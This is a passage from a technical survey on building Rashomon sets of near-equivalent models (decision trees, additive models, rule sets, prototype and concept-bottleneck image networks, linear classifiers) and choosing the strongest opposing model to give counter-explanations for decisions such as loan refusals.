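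Many trees in the list may also be redundant. If a split leads to two leaves that predict the same class, it makes the tree larger without changing any prediction. SORTD includes such trees by default but can leave them out, and a lender looking for opposing models should exclude them.

PRAXIS, the algorithm in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), gives up the guarantee of a complete list to gain more speed. Before exploring a split, it uses a quick method to complete both sides with good subtrees, and it drops the split if the total exceeds the limit. A better subtree might have met the limit, so PRAXIS can miss trees that qualify. In the paper's tests, however, it regularly recovered almost the whole set and was orders of magnitude faster than earlier algorithms. The missing trees matter to an applicant only if none of the recovered trees opposes the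 decision. If PRAXIS finds no opposing tree, that is therefore slightly weaker evidence that none exists than the same result from TreeFARMS.

TreeFARMS, SORTD and PRAXIS all need yes-or-no features, so the developer must first cut credit use at a few chosen values. Heile and colleagues designed ArborEnum for continuous features. It can cover every possible cut because it rules out many at a time. Moving a cut past one borrower changes the number of errors by at most one. Suppose a tree's score is the number of borrowers it misclassifies plus a penalty for each leaf, and the limit is 75. If the best tree with a given cut scores 85, every tree with that cut moved by fewer than ten borrowers will still score above 75, so ArborEnum can skip those cuts.

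These algorithms evaluate trees by the classes they predict. *Falling Trees* (2026) points out that existing methods for listing trees, rule lists and rule sets do not consider class probabilities. A lender that also wants to show each tree's estimated risk has to check separately that those estimates are accurate.

### An ellipsoid of additive models

If each curve in a generalized additive model is a series of steps, the model is a list of step heights, or weights. The weights can vary continuously, so infinitely many models are near-equivalent and no algorithm can list them all. Heile and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhong and colleagues that instead samples around a convex region centred on the best weights.

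The region is an ellipsoid, and its formula follows from the shape of the loss. At the best weights w*, the loss is at its lowest point and has no slope. Close to that point, it rises by about ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), where the matrix H records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The models within ε of the best are then approximately

{ w : (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2ε }

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data determine the weights closely and long in directions where the weights can change with little increase in loss. Suppose a lender's model has one weight for credit use and one for the number of cards with a balance, and the two features are strongly correlated. Let H have 0.20 on its diagonal and 0.18 elsewhere, and let ε be 0.01. If both weights change by equal amounts, each can change by up to 0.16 in the same direction or up to 0.71 in opposite directions. The data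 determine the combined effect of the two features much more closely than how that effect is divided between them.

If the reference model gives both features a weight of 0.5, a near-equivalent model could have weights of 1.21 and −0.21. The second feature would then count in the applicant's favour, whereas it counts against her in the reference model. This may be a real alternative account of the data, or it may be an artefact of the correlation between the features that no loan officer would accept. The lender can exclude such models by requiring, for example, that predicted risk never falls as credit use rises.

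The approximation's accuracy depends on the loss and the tolerance. It is exact for squared error. For the logistic loss, which is common in classification, it gets worse further from the centre. A simple example is a model with a single weight, which gives everyone the same risk, fitted to data in which 30% of borrowers defaulted. With ε = 0.01, the true rise in loss is 0.0096 at one end of the approximate range and 0.0104 at the other, both close to ε. With ε = 0.1, the rises are 0.086 and 0.110, so the range includes some models whose loss exceeds the tolerance and misses others that are within it.

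The developer can correct most of this with little computation by sampling from a slightly larger ellipsoid, calculating each sampled model's actual loss and discarding those over the limit. A more serious restriction is that each ellipsoid covers only one choice of variables and steps. If the reference model relies on credit use and length of history, its ellipsoid contains no model that relies on late payments instead. The developer needs a separate ellipsoid for each choice and has to compare them all against the same lowest loss. However, the developer can use the formula to calculate the strongest opponent for a particular applicant without sampling.

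### Sampling and counting rule sets

A rule set is a collection of "if" conditions, such as "uses over 60% of her credit limit and has a history under ten years". The model predicts default if at least one rule applies and repayment if none does. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) starts from a list of candidate rules that each cover many cases. It scores a rule set by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule.

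The exact algorithm adds rules one at a time. Once a rule has wrongly flagged a borrower who repaid, adding more rules can't undo the mistake, so the rate of these false alarms plus the penalty so far is a lower bound on the score of every larger set that begins with the same rules. If that bound is over the limit, the algorithm discards all of those larger sets.

The number of qualifying rule sets grows exponentially as the limit rises, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Ciaperoni and colleagues instead estimate the number using random constraints. Each constraint selects about half of the candidate rules at random. It then keeps only the rule sets that contain an even number of those rules, or only those that contain an odd number, which removes roughly half of all rule sets. Ten constraints leave about one in 1,024, so if the algorithm finds 12 qualifying rule sets among those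 left, it estimates a total of 12 × 1,024, or about 12,300. It repeats the process with new constraints and takes the median. Picking at random from the qualifying rule sets that remain also gives a nearly uniform sample of the whole Rashomon set.

In a small test on credit data with 30 candidate rules, the exact algorithm found 2,807 rule sets in 0.07 seconds. The method that uses random constraints estimated 2,810 in 1.6 seconds. A third method, which explores a random part of the search tree, estimated 2,465 in 0.8 seconds. Checking every rule set without bounds took almost nine hours. So the exact algorithm is the better choice at a strict tolerance, and the two approximate methods are worthwhile only when a very large number of rule sets qualify.

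A sample of the near-equivalent models is enough for some purposes. Ciaperoni and colleagues drew 400 of the 2,003 rule sets in one COMPAS example and found nearly the same range of importance for each feature as in the full set. Sampling is less reliable for finding a model that makes the opposite prediction if such models are rare. If 1% of the models make the opposite prediction, 400 random draws will miss all of them about 2% of the time. If only 0.1% do, the draws will miss all of them about 67% of the time.

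These rule sets are less suitable for counter-explanations for two reasons. First, the tolerances in the experiments were loose. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe one COMPAS set as having similar accuracy, but its accuracies range from 56% to 65%. Second, the rules describe only one class. When the opposing model predicts default, the loan officer can see the rule that applies, but when it predicts repayment, the officer can see only that no rule applies, which is little to weigh. A lender that expects to argue mostly for repayment could instead write rules that describe borrowers who repay.

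### Retraining when no exact method exists

For random forests, neural networks and most other models, the practical option is to train many versions and keep the accurate ones. The developer can vary the random seed, the settings and the training data. Bootstrapping, for example, varies the data by drawing cases at random from the original data, with repeats allowed.

Experiments with trees suggest that this should work badly. Xin and colleagues trained random forests for as long as TreeFARMS took to list the Rashomon set for COMPAS, then counted how many of the forests' trees were in that set. The forests produced about 69 such trees a second, and TreeFARMS about 87,500. On Monk2, a method that samples trees from a Bayesian model found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, most of them outside the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues concluded that such methods find at best a tiny fraction of the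 set.

But a small share of the trees can reveal most of the disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* compares retraining with TreeFARMS on three datasets by counting the cases on which each method's models disagree. On COMPAS, the more than two million trees from TreeFARMS disagreed on about 52% of cases. Just 500 retrained trees disagreed on about 48%, missing about one contested case in 13. On the other two datasets, retraining also found somewhat fewer contested cases than TreeFARMS. The comparison used a generous tolerance of five percentage points of the penalised score. It covers only trees, because the true number of contested cases is unknown for most other model classes.

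The result seems to conflict with Marx and colleagues' experiment, in which retrained logistic regressions missed most of the contested cases. The studies used different model classes and tolerances, but the difference in training data probably matters too. Marx and colleagues changed only the settings when retraining, whereas the 500 trees were also trained on different bootstrap samples.

Another experiment in the AI Act paper used artificial data in which half the cases came from a region where both classes were equally common, so good models should split evenly on them. Even 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 cases, with varied settings and seeds, missed much of this conflict, while 200 trees trained on bootstrapped data came close to the right answer. Varying the data also worked better in most tests with other datasets and model types, including neural networks and logistic regression.

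Retraining has an advantage over a complete list because it tends to produce models that a developer might have deployed, whereas TreeFARMS gives equal standing to trees that no ordinary training run would reach. This fits with what Freiesleben and colleagues argue, that competing models should come from the same selection process as the lender's own. The lender can also store a few hundred retrained models and reuse them for every new applicant.

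*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) presents a more directed search that works with any model class and loss. It looks for a small number of near-equivalent models whose explanations differ as much as possible. On one artificial task and five real datasets, it covered a similar or wider range of feature attributions than exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A lender would still have to check how many of the sampled models oppose its decision.

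### Choosing the tolerance, the loss and the model class

A larger tolerance makes more people eligible for a counter-explanation but allows the opposing models to be less accurate. Both effects appear in a class of models small enough to list by hand. Suppose ten past borrowers, in order of increasing credit use, had these outcomes: repaid, repaid, defaulted, repaid, repaid, defaulted, repaid, defaulted, defaulted, defaulted. Each model is a single cut that predicts repayment for borrowers below it and default for those above it. There are 11 possible cuts, including one below all ten borrowers and one above all ten. The reference model cuts between the fifth and sixth borrowers and makes two errors.

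| Extra errors allowed | Models in the set | Contested borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |

With no extra errors, the only other model cuts between the seventh and eighth borrowers, so only the sixth and seventh are contested. Allowing one extra error makes four more borrowers contested. Allowing three makes every borrower contested, but only because the set then includes one model that predicts default for everyone and another that predicts repayment for everyone. Each is right for half the borrowers. A lender that increases ε until every applicant has an opposing model may end up using models that make the same prediction for everyone.

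A better way to set the tolerance is to base it on how small a difference in accuracy the data can detect. If two models disagree on 15% of 2,000 held-out borrowers and are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(0.15/2000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A gap of one point could easily be chance, so a tolerance of one point is reasonable. With 100,000 held-out borrowers, the standard error is about 0.12 points, and a one-point gap would be real evidence that one model is better.

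Another is to ask which tree the lender would have chosen if its data had been slightly different. Xin and colleagues prove that if any group of K cases out of n is removed, the best tree for the remaining data is still in the original Rashomon set, provided that

ε ≥ 2K / (n · Obj(t*))

For the lender's best tree, which scores 0.32, removing 1% of borrowers gives ε ≥ 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. The lender could then say that its set includes every tree it might have ended up with if 1% of its records had been missing. This condition is sufficient, so a smaller tolerance may also work.

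The leaf penalty complicates both calculations, because trees with similar scores can differ in accuracy. With ε = 10%, the lender's limit is 0.352. A tree with two leaves has a penalty of only 0.02, so it can misclassify up to 33.2% of borrowers, 5.2 percentage points more than the best tree. If the lender wants to call an opponent equally accurate, it should set a separate limit on the error rate and remove trees that exceed it.

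The choice of loss also matters when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a tree that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate and may well be in the set, but it gives no reasons specific to the applicant. On balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, this tree scores no better than guessing. Xin and colleagues show that a large enough set based on ordinary accuracy contains every tree that qualifies on balanced accuracy or the F1 score, so developers can filter that set instead of running a new search.

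TreeFARMS and the other exact algorithms measure loss on the training data, which suits an exhaustive search but may admit overfitted trees. The lender can keep only the trees that also do well on held-out cases, but with millions of candidates, some will pass this test by luck. The lender therefore needs a further set of cases, not used in the selection, to estimate the chosen opponent's accuracy.

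The model class should be readable to users and accurate enough for the problem. Before building a Rashomon set of short trees, the lender can compare the best tree with a boosted ensemble or another flexible model on held-out borrowers. If the two are about equally accurate, as on the FICO data, the lender loses little by taking both the reference model and its opponents from the trees. If the tree is clearly worse, a larger ε will only add more weak models, so the lender should try better features or a richer class, such as additive models. The lender can also search several readable classes, applying the same limit on held-out error to each. A points score or an additive model might then provide the case for approving an applicant whom every near-equivalent tree would refuse.

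## Finding the near-equivalent models for images

An image has no ready-made features like credit use or late payments, so a neural network has to compute features from the pixels. The network may have millions of adjustable weights, so no algorithm can list every network that performs about equally well. But developers can build part of this Rashomon set for two kinds of interpretable image classifier. Prototypical-part networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, and concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "stripes". The researchers who built these sets wanted to correct, compare and combine models, and did not test opposing explanations on users.

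### Comparing image parts with training examples

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical-part network, or ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 bird species. Its feature extractor, an ordinary image network, divides a photo into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per species. Each prototype is the description of a patch from a training photo, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.

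For each prototype, the network finds the most similar patch in the new photo. If d is the distance between the two lists of numbers, the similarity score is

log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + c) ]

where c is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. The score is high for a close match and near zero for a poor one. In one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The network multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species and converts the totals into probabilities.

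ProtoPNet uses the matches it shows the user to calculate its prediction. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. A high similarity score means only that the network represents two patches similarly, so a person may not see the resemblance.

The stored prototypes also limit the evidence an opposing model can provide. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, found a species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes showed nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five showed background. A counter-explanation from such a network might show the same wing pattern several times, or show a branch instead of the bird. Lin and Wright's alternative gives each of a species' prototypes its own feature extractor and penalises matches with the background. Accuracy on the bird photos rose from 76.1% to 81.7%, and the prototypes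 covered more of the labelled body parts.

### Varying the last layer of a prototype network

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, which starts from one trained ProtoPNet, fixes its feature extractor and prototypes, and varies only the last-layer weights. Each photo's similarity scores therefore stay the same, and the near-equivalent sets of weights form approximately an ellipsoid, as they do for additive models.

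Proto-RSet lets a prototype count only towards its own species. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, the model therefore has 2,000 weights instead of the 400,000 it would need if every prototype could count for or against every species. The matrix that defines the ellipsoid shrinks from 160 billion entries to four million. This restriction suits counter-explanations because the case for a species consists only of parts that resemble it.

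In an invented example, a birdwatcher photographs a sparrow. The reference model predicts a clay-coloured sparrow, and another model from the same Proto-RSet predicts a Brewer's sparrow:

| Prototype | Similarity | Reference weight | Reference points | Alternative weight | Alternative points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clay-coloured: head | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Clay-coloured: wing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
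| **Clay-coloured total** | | | **6.8** | | **6.0** |
| Brewer's: head | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Brewer's: nape | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| **Brewer's total** | | | **6.0** | | **6.9** |

The explanation would pair the bird's head with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow from the training photos. The counter-explanation would pair the bird's nape with the nape of a Brewer's sparrow. Both models compute the same similarity for each part and differ only in how much weight they give each match. The reference model had already matched the nape, so the counter-explanation is close to the evidence for that model's runner-up. It also shows that a near-equivalent model gives the nape enough weight to change the answer. A birdwatcher who knows which part separates the two species could use that information.

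### Removing and requiring prototypes

If a user distrusts a prototype, Proto-RSet can restrict the set to models that give that prototype a weight of zero. These models form a smaller ellipsoid, in which the other weights change to compensate. If no such model exists, the prototype is indispensable at that tolerance. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a model that had predicted a least auklet, the weight of another prototype of that species rose from 5.0 to 9.0. The model still predicted a least auklet, but for different reasons.

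A user can also require a prototype by setting a minimum for its weight. Proto-RSet then looks for the weights closest to the centre of the ellipsoid that satisfy every minimum. If those weights lie outside the ellipsoid, no model in the approximate set meets the requirements. The same calculation could search for an opposing model, because "the Brewer's total is at least as high as the clay-coloured total" is also a linear condition on the weights. Donnelly and colleagues did not try this, but it would show whether the approximate set contains an opposing model for a particular photo. Failing to find one by random sampling doesn't prove that none exists.

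The tests of Proto-RSet used photos of birds, cars and dogs, with six feature extractors for each. Each starting network took 72 hours of tuning on a graphics processor, and building the set of near-equivalent models then took less than 20 minutes. Up to 100 random prototypes were then removed one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Setting a prototype's weights to zero without adjusting the other weights lowered accuracy. Models counted as near-equivalent if their loss on the training data was within 10% of the best model's, so, as with trees, a developer would still have to check an opponent's accuracy on held-out photos.

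Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether people without training in machine learning could recognise faulty prototypes. They added a coloured square to every training photo of 100 species, using a different colour for each species, so the network learned to match both the squares and the birds. They recruited 51 people online and excluded 20 who had found too few of the faulty prototypes or removed too many sound ones. The other 31 removed an average of 81 prototypes, about three times the 27 that the researchers considered clearly faulty, yet accuracy fell by only half a point. The computation took about 2 minutes per person, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network. These results suggest that ordinary users can spot some bad visual evidence, though a coloured square is much easier to dismiss than a misleading part of a bird, such as its nape.

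The test on skin lesions showed a limit of using fixed prototypes. The network sorted lesions into seven categories using 21 prototypes, and Donnelly and colleagues judged that ten of these were duplicates or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of the ten raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet found no near-equivalent model without the tenth, and removing it anyway lowered accuracy to 57.9%. Any model in that set would therefore have had to use this doubtful prototype as evidence for its category.

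Proto-RSet can expand the set by drawing more candidate prototypes from patches of the training images. With 25 extra candidates, the researchers could remove all ten original prototypes they objected to, and nine new ones that showed mostly background, without changing the accuracy. A developer who finds no opposing model, or only one that relies on bad prototypes, could also add candidates.

Proto-RSet also works with many later versions of ProtoPNet, as long as the last layer is still a weighted sum that the network converts into probabilities. That excludes ProtoTree, which uses the prototypes inside a decision tree, according to the medical imaging survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026).

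### Predicting through named concepts

With a prototype network, the user has to work out what two matching patches have in common, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict a list of concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the class is a grade of arthritis. For the 200 bird species, the network predicts 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

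How much accuracy the concept models lose, if any, depends on the task and the training. On the bird photos, the concept model misclassified 24.0% when Koh and colleagues trained its two steps separately and 19.9% when they trained them together, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the concept models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

Users can also correct a concept's value. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, she can change the value, and the model recalculates the grade. Such corrections improved accuracy substantially in simulations. But they require the model's concepts to match the real ones, which the labels can make hard to judge. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. A model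 trained on such labels may predict the typical features of a species, including some not visible in the photo.

### Training several concept models at once

*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a "Rashomon slice", a small group of accurate models that differ in their concept predictions. In most of the experiments, the slice has ten models, which all use the same pretrained feature extractor.

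Each model has its own adapters, which are small trainable corrections to the fixed layers. Where the extractor multiplies by a matrix W, model m multiplies by W + UₘVₘ, where Uₘ and Vₘ have far fewer entries than W. If W has 384 rows and 384 columns, it has 147,456 entries, while a correction of rank eight has only 6,144 trainable numbers. Each model also has its own layers for predicting the concepts and the class.

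Feng and colleagues train all the models together to minimise

largest class loss + λ · largest concept loss − α · average diversity

The first two terms use the largest loss, so training focuses on the model that is performing worst and none falls far behind. A model's diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between its concept predictions and those of the other models, so α rewards models whose concept predictions differ for the same image.

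After training, a model belongs to the Rashomon set if the sum of its class error and average concept error on validation images is within 0.03 of the reference model's. Because the limit applies to the sum, a model that predicts concepts as accurately as the reference model could be three percentage points worse at predicting the class, although Feng and colleagues describe the limit as about 1.5 points for each error. As with trees, a developer should therefore limit class error separately.

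In another invented example, a photo shows a small blue bird. The reference model predicts an indigo bunting, and another model in the slice predicts a blue grosbeak. A concept score above zero means that the concept is probably present, and a score of +1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. Each model multiplies its scores by weights, and here a positive result favours the grosbeak:

| Concept | Reference model | Alternative model |
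| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown wing bars | −1.0 × 1.5 = −1.5 | +1.0 × 1.2 = +1.2 |
| Heavy bill | +0.5 × 1.0 = +0.5 | +0.5 × 1.2 = +0.6 |
| Small body | +1.0 × −0.4 = −0.4 | +1.0 × −0.5 = −0.5 |
| **Total** | **−1.4 (bunting)** | **+1.3 (grosbeak)** |

The explanation for the bunting is that the bird is small and has no brown wing bars, while the counter-explanation is that it has brown wing bars and a heavy bill. Unlike the two sparrow models, these models differ on what is in the photo, so the user can check the wing. If she finds no bars and changes the alternative model's score for wing bars to −1.0, its total falls to −1.1 and it also predicts a bunting.

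### Accuracy, diversity and cost

Feng and colleagues used five datasets: animals, everyday objects, birds, skin lesions and faces. In their 2025 preprint, the ten bird models averaged 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for ten models trained separately from different random seeds. The two groups' concepts were about equally accurate, at 90.0% and 90.2%.

To measure the variety of reasons, they took the ten most important concepts in each model that met the tolerance and counted how many different concepts appeared in total:

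| Dataset | Rashomon slice | Separately trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 59 | 43 |
| Everyday objects | 61 | 36 |
| Birds | 63 | 51 |
| Skin lesions | 57 | 36 |
| Faces | 6 | 6 |

The face data had only six concepts, so every method used all of them. In the animal data, one model identified beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another also relied on their small size and their teeth. These differences affected the models' accuracy when the researchers reversed the predictions for sets of five concepts in photos of tigers. Some models lost none, while others lost up to 99.5 percentage points.

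Training the slice's ten models on the animal data took 2.8 gibibytes of memory, compared with 37 for ten separate models, because the slice's models share the extractor and the program holds the intermediate results of only one model at a time. Training the slice took longer, about 41 hours compared with 8, because it needed 176 passes through the data instead of 34, at about 14 minutes per pass.

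A concept's name can also be misleading, because its score can carry hidden information. For example, a model might encode the species in slight variations of its "wing colour" score. Rewarding diversity could encourage this leakage, but on the animal data Feng and colleagues found slightly less of it in the slice than in similar models trained without the diversity term. Some leakage remains, so a developer should check a concept before presenting it as an argument.

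### Confused classes and abstention

Some classes are easy to mistake for each other, and this is where a second model would be most useful. Feng and colleagues combined the predictions of the models in each group and compared the results for two such pairs:

| Class | Separately trained models | Rashomon slice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indigo bunting | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| Blue grosbeak | 72.7% | 81.3% |
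| Bobcat | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Leopard | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The gains were largest for the classes that the separate models had done worse on. This suggests that the models in the slice contribute different useful evidence. But their predictions were combined, so the result doesn't show how often a single dissenting model is right.

The abstention experiment comes closer to using an opponent's argument. When too few models agree on a class, the system asks an expert whether a concept is present. It then gives more weight to the models that predicted it correctly, and either accepts the weighted majority's prediction, asks about another concept or abstains. For the small blue bird, the reference model gave "no wing bars" a probability of 73% and the alternative gave it 27%. If an expert confirmed that the bird had no wing bars, the reference model would receive 2.7 times the alternative's weight.

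Feng and colleagues tested this on images of beavers and of dermatofibroma, a type of skin lesion. Their system made predictions for more images, with fewer questions, than one that estimates uncertainty from a single model, and its predictions were more accurate. A person who sees both explanations could settle some disagreements in the same way, by checking the concept on which the models differ.

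### Limits of a shared feature extractor

Both methods search only part of the Rashomon set. All of Proto-RSet's models use the same patch descriptions, so if the extractor blurs a mark that separates two species, no choice of weights in the last layer will recover it. Feng and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that vary only the last layer. Their adapters change more than that layer, but their models still differ mostly in the deeper layers.

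Models from the slice also disagreed about the class less often than separately trained models did. In the preprint's bird tests, two models from the slice predicted different species for an average of 12.5% of photos, compared with 15.5% for two separately trained models. On the animal data, with another extractor, the figures were 4.6% and 9.2%. The diversity term rewards differences in concept predictions, even when the models predict the same class. For counter-explanations, a developer could add a term that rewards disagreement about the class on unlabelled images.

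Enlarging the slice may not help much. When Feng and colleagues increased it from 10 to 30 models on the everyday objects, the models became less accurate and, on two of three measures, less diverse. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* also found that more models do not necessarily disagree more. Its experiments used 100 networks for each source of randomness and included photos of clothing and everyday objects. Changing the order of the training data generally produced more near-equivalent networks, but changing the initial weights often produced more conflicting predictions.

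A developer who finds no opponent with one extractor should therefore try others. Chen and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets with different extractors on uncropped bird photos. Alone, they were 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accurate, but adding their scores gave 80.8%. The combined model must have corrected the best network on at least 5% of the photos, and the three networks can't all have made the same prediction on those photos. The developer could build a Proto-RSet around each network and search every set for an opponent, using the same error limit for all of them. Each additional extractor requires training another network, but only once.

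## Choosing the strongest opposing model and stating its case

A Rashomon set may contain no opponent for one applicant and thousands for another. A loan officer has time to read perhaps one opposing explanation, so the lender has to choose which model will supply it. The obvious choice is the strongest, but different definitions of "strongest" can pick different models. Suppose the lender has 2,000 past borrowers and finds four trees that predict repayment for the applicant it refused:

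| Tree | Path to "repay" | Past borrowers at the leaf | Share who repaid | Error of the whole tree | Features new to the officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | No late payments in two years; at most three credit applications in six months | 400 | 70% | 28.0% | 2 |
| Mortgage | No late payments in two years; has a mortgage; opened no card in three years | 20 | 90% | 28.6% | 3 |
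| Cards | Holds fewer than five cards | 1,100 | 66% | 28.9% | 1 |
| Cut-offs | Uses under 90% of her limit; history over seven years | 150 | 58% | 28.8% | 0 |

The mortgage tree is the most confident, but its 90% is based on only 20 borrowers (18 of 20). A 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 70% to 97%, and if the lender compares thousands of trees, the highest share will often be due to luck. The cards tree has the most past cases behind it, but its leaf holds more than half of all borrowers, so the lender learns little from it about this applicant. A rule that covered everyone would have even more cases behind it.

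The applications tree has the lowest loss, matching the 28% error of the lender's own tree. The cut-offs tree uses only the two features the officer has already seen. She can quickly compare it with the lender's tree, because the two differ only in their cut-offs for heavy credit use and short history. But it shows her no new facts, and it predicts repayment with a probability of only 58%.

Choosing the tree with the lowest loss is the best default because loss depends on how the whole tree performs. Ranking by confidence favours the tree with the most confident leaf, which may not be the most reliable. The lender can also require a minimum number of borrowers at the leaf, such as 50. The errors in the table differ by at most 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, so the lender could reasonably use the number of new features to choose among the remaining trees.

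### Finding the lowest-loss opponent directly

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues compute the lowest-loss opponent without listing the others. For each person i, they solve

minimise the number of training errors of h, subject to h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

where h₀ is the reference model. An integer-programming solver finds the best such classifier and proves that no other makes fewer errors. If it runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower bounds on the fewest errors possible. When the lower bound exceeds the tolerance, the person has no opponent in that class of models, which random sampling could never establish.

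In one COMPAS example, the reference model predicted that a person would be rearrested. The lowest-loss opponent had the same error as the reference model (32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing) and made the same prediction for everyone in the test set. But its weights were quite different. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 points in the reference model and 10.3 in the opponent, while having five or more prior offences added 16.6 points in the reference model and 10.1 in the opponent. Because an opponent like this disagrees with the reference model about very few people, its overall accuracy is little evidence that it is right about them.

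*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* applies the same idea to estimated risks. For a chosen probability p, it finds the lowest-loss logistic regression that gives the person a risk of at most p (or at least p, if the reference estimate is below p). Repeating this for a series of probabilities shows how much accuracy is lost with each further change in the estimate. If the reference model predicts default and the lender's threshold is 50%, the lowest-loss opposing model is the one found just below 50%. The most confident opposing model is the one that gives the person the lowest risk while keeping its loss within the tolerance.

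Whether an opposing model exists can depend on the decision threshold. In the paper's illustration, two models with losses of 0.41 and 0.42 give the same yes-or-no predictions but estimate one case's risk at 9.3% and 40%. A lender that refuses applicants above 50% risk would approve this one under either model, but if it lowered the cutoff to 20%, it would approve the applicant under the first model and refuse them under the second.

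### The strongest linear opponent

Near the best weights, a formula gives both the most confident linear opponent at any tolerance and the tolerance at which the first opponent appears. Let an applicant's score be θᵀx, where a positive score predicts default, and let θ̂ be the reference model's weights. As with additive models, the near-equivalent models approximately fill the ellipsoid (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ 2ε, where H records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Write δ for the change in weights, θ − θ̂. This changes the applicant's score by δᵀx, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large that change can be:

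|δᵀx| ≤ √(δᵀHδ) · √(xᵀH⁻¹x) ≤ √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives the applicant is therefore

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

and the model that gives it is

θ = θ̂ − √(2ε) · H⁻¹x / √(xᵀH⁻¹x)

If the reference model predicts default, its score is positive, and an opponent first appears when the lowest score reaches zero. Solving for the tolerance gives

ε₀ = (θ̂ᵀx)² / (2xᵀH⁻¹x)

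An applicant can have a low ε₀ because her score is close to zero or because xᵀH⁻¹x is large, which means that her score depends on weights that the data leave uncertain. The greatest possible change in score grows with the square root of the tolerance, so the lender must quadruple the tolerance to double that change.

Suppose the model has two features, heavy credit use and a clean payment record, and the applicant has both, so x = (1, 1). The reference weights are θ̂ = (0.8, −0.3), and H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 5 and 20. Her score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of default. Since xᵀH⁻¹x is 25, opposing models first appear at ε₀ = 0.25/50 = 0.005. With ε = 0.02, the score can fall by √(0.04 × 25) = 1, to −0.5.

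| Model | Weight of credit use | Weight of clean record | Score | Probability of default | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 62% | 0 |
| Tie, where opponents begin | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 50% | 0.005 |
| Strongest opponent | 0.6 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.02 |
| Strongest if only the record's weight changes | 0.8 | −1.19 | −0.39 | 40% | 0.02 |

The reference model predicts default because it gives the applicant's heavy credit use more weight than her clean payment record, while the strongest opposing model predicts repayment because it does the reverse. Their scores differ by one point, of which 0.8 comes from the weight on the payment record and 0.2 from the weight on credit use. The officer should therefore concentrate on how much the payment record shows about this applicant.

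That question is even simpler in the last row of the table, where the two models give credit use the same weight and differ only in the weight of the record. The opposing model is still almost as confident as before. If only the weight of credit use could change, the score would fall to 0.05 and no opposing model would exist at this tolerance. With dozens of features, the unrestricted formula usually changes every weight a little, which makes the opposing case long and vague. To limit the changes to a few features, the developer applies the same formula with only those features' entries in x and H.

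The formula has the same errors as the ellipsoid, so the developer should calculate the opposing model's actual loss. If that loss is over the limit, the developer can move the weights back towards θ̂, which lowers any convex loss, and then check whether the model still predicts repayment.

*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) already finds the smallest and largest predictions for a new case among all models whose loss is below a chosen level, and works this out for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. The purpose is to show how far researchers could shift a result by adjusting their data or settings.

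Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, prove the closed form above but use it for recourse, meaning advice on what a refused applicant could change to win approval. They look for the smallest change to x that makes even the least favourable model in the ellipsoid approve. A counter-explanation instead keeps the applicant's features fixed and looks for the model that most strongly opposes the prediction.

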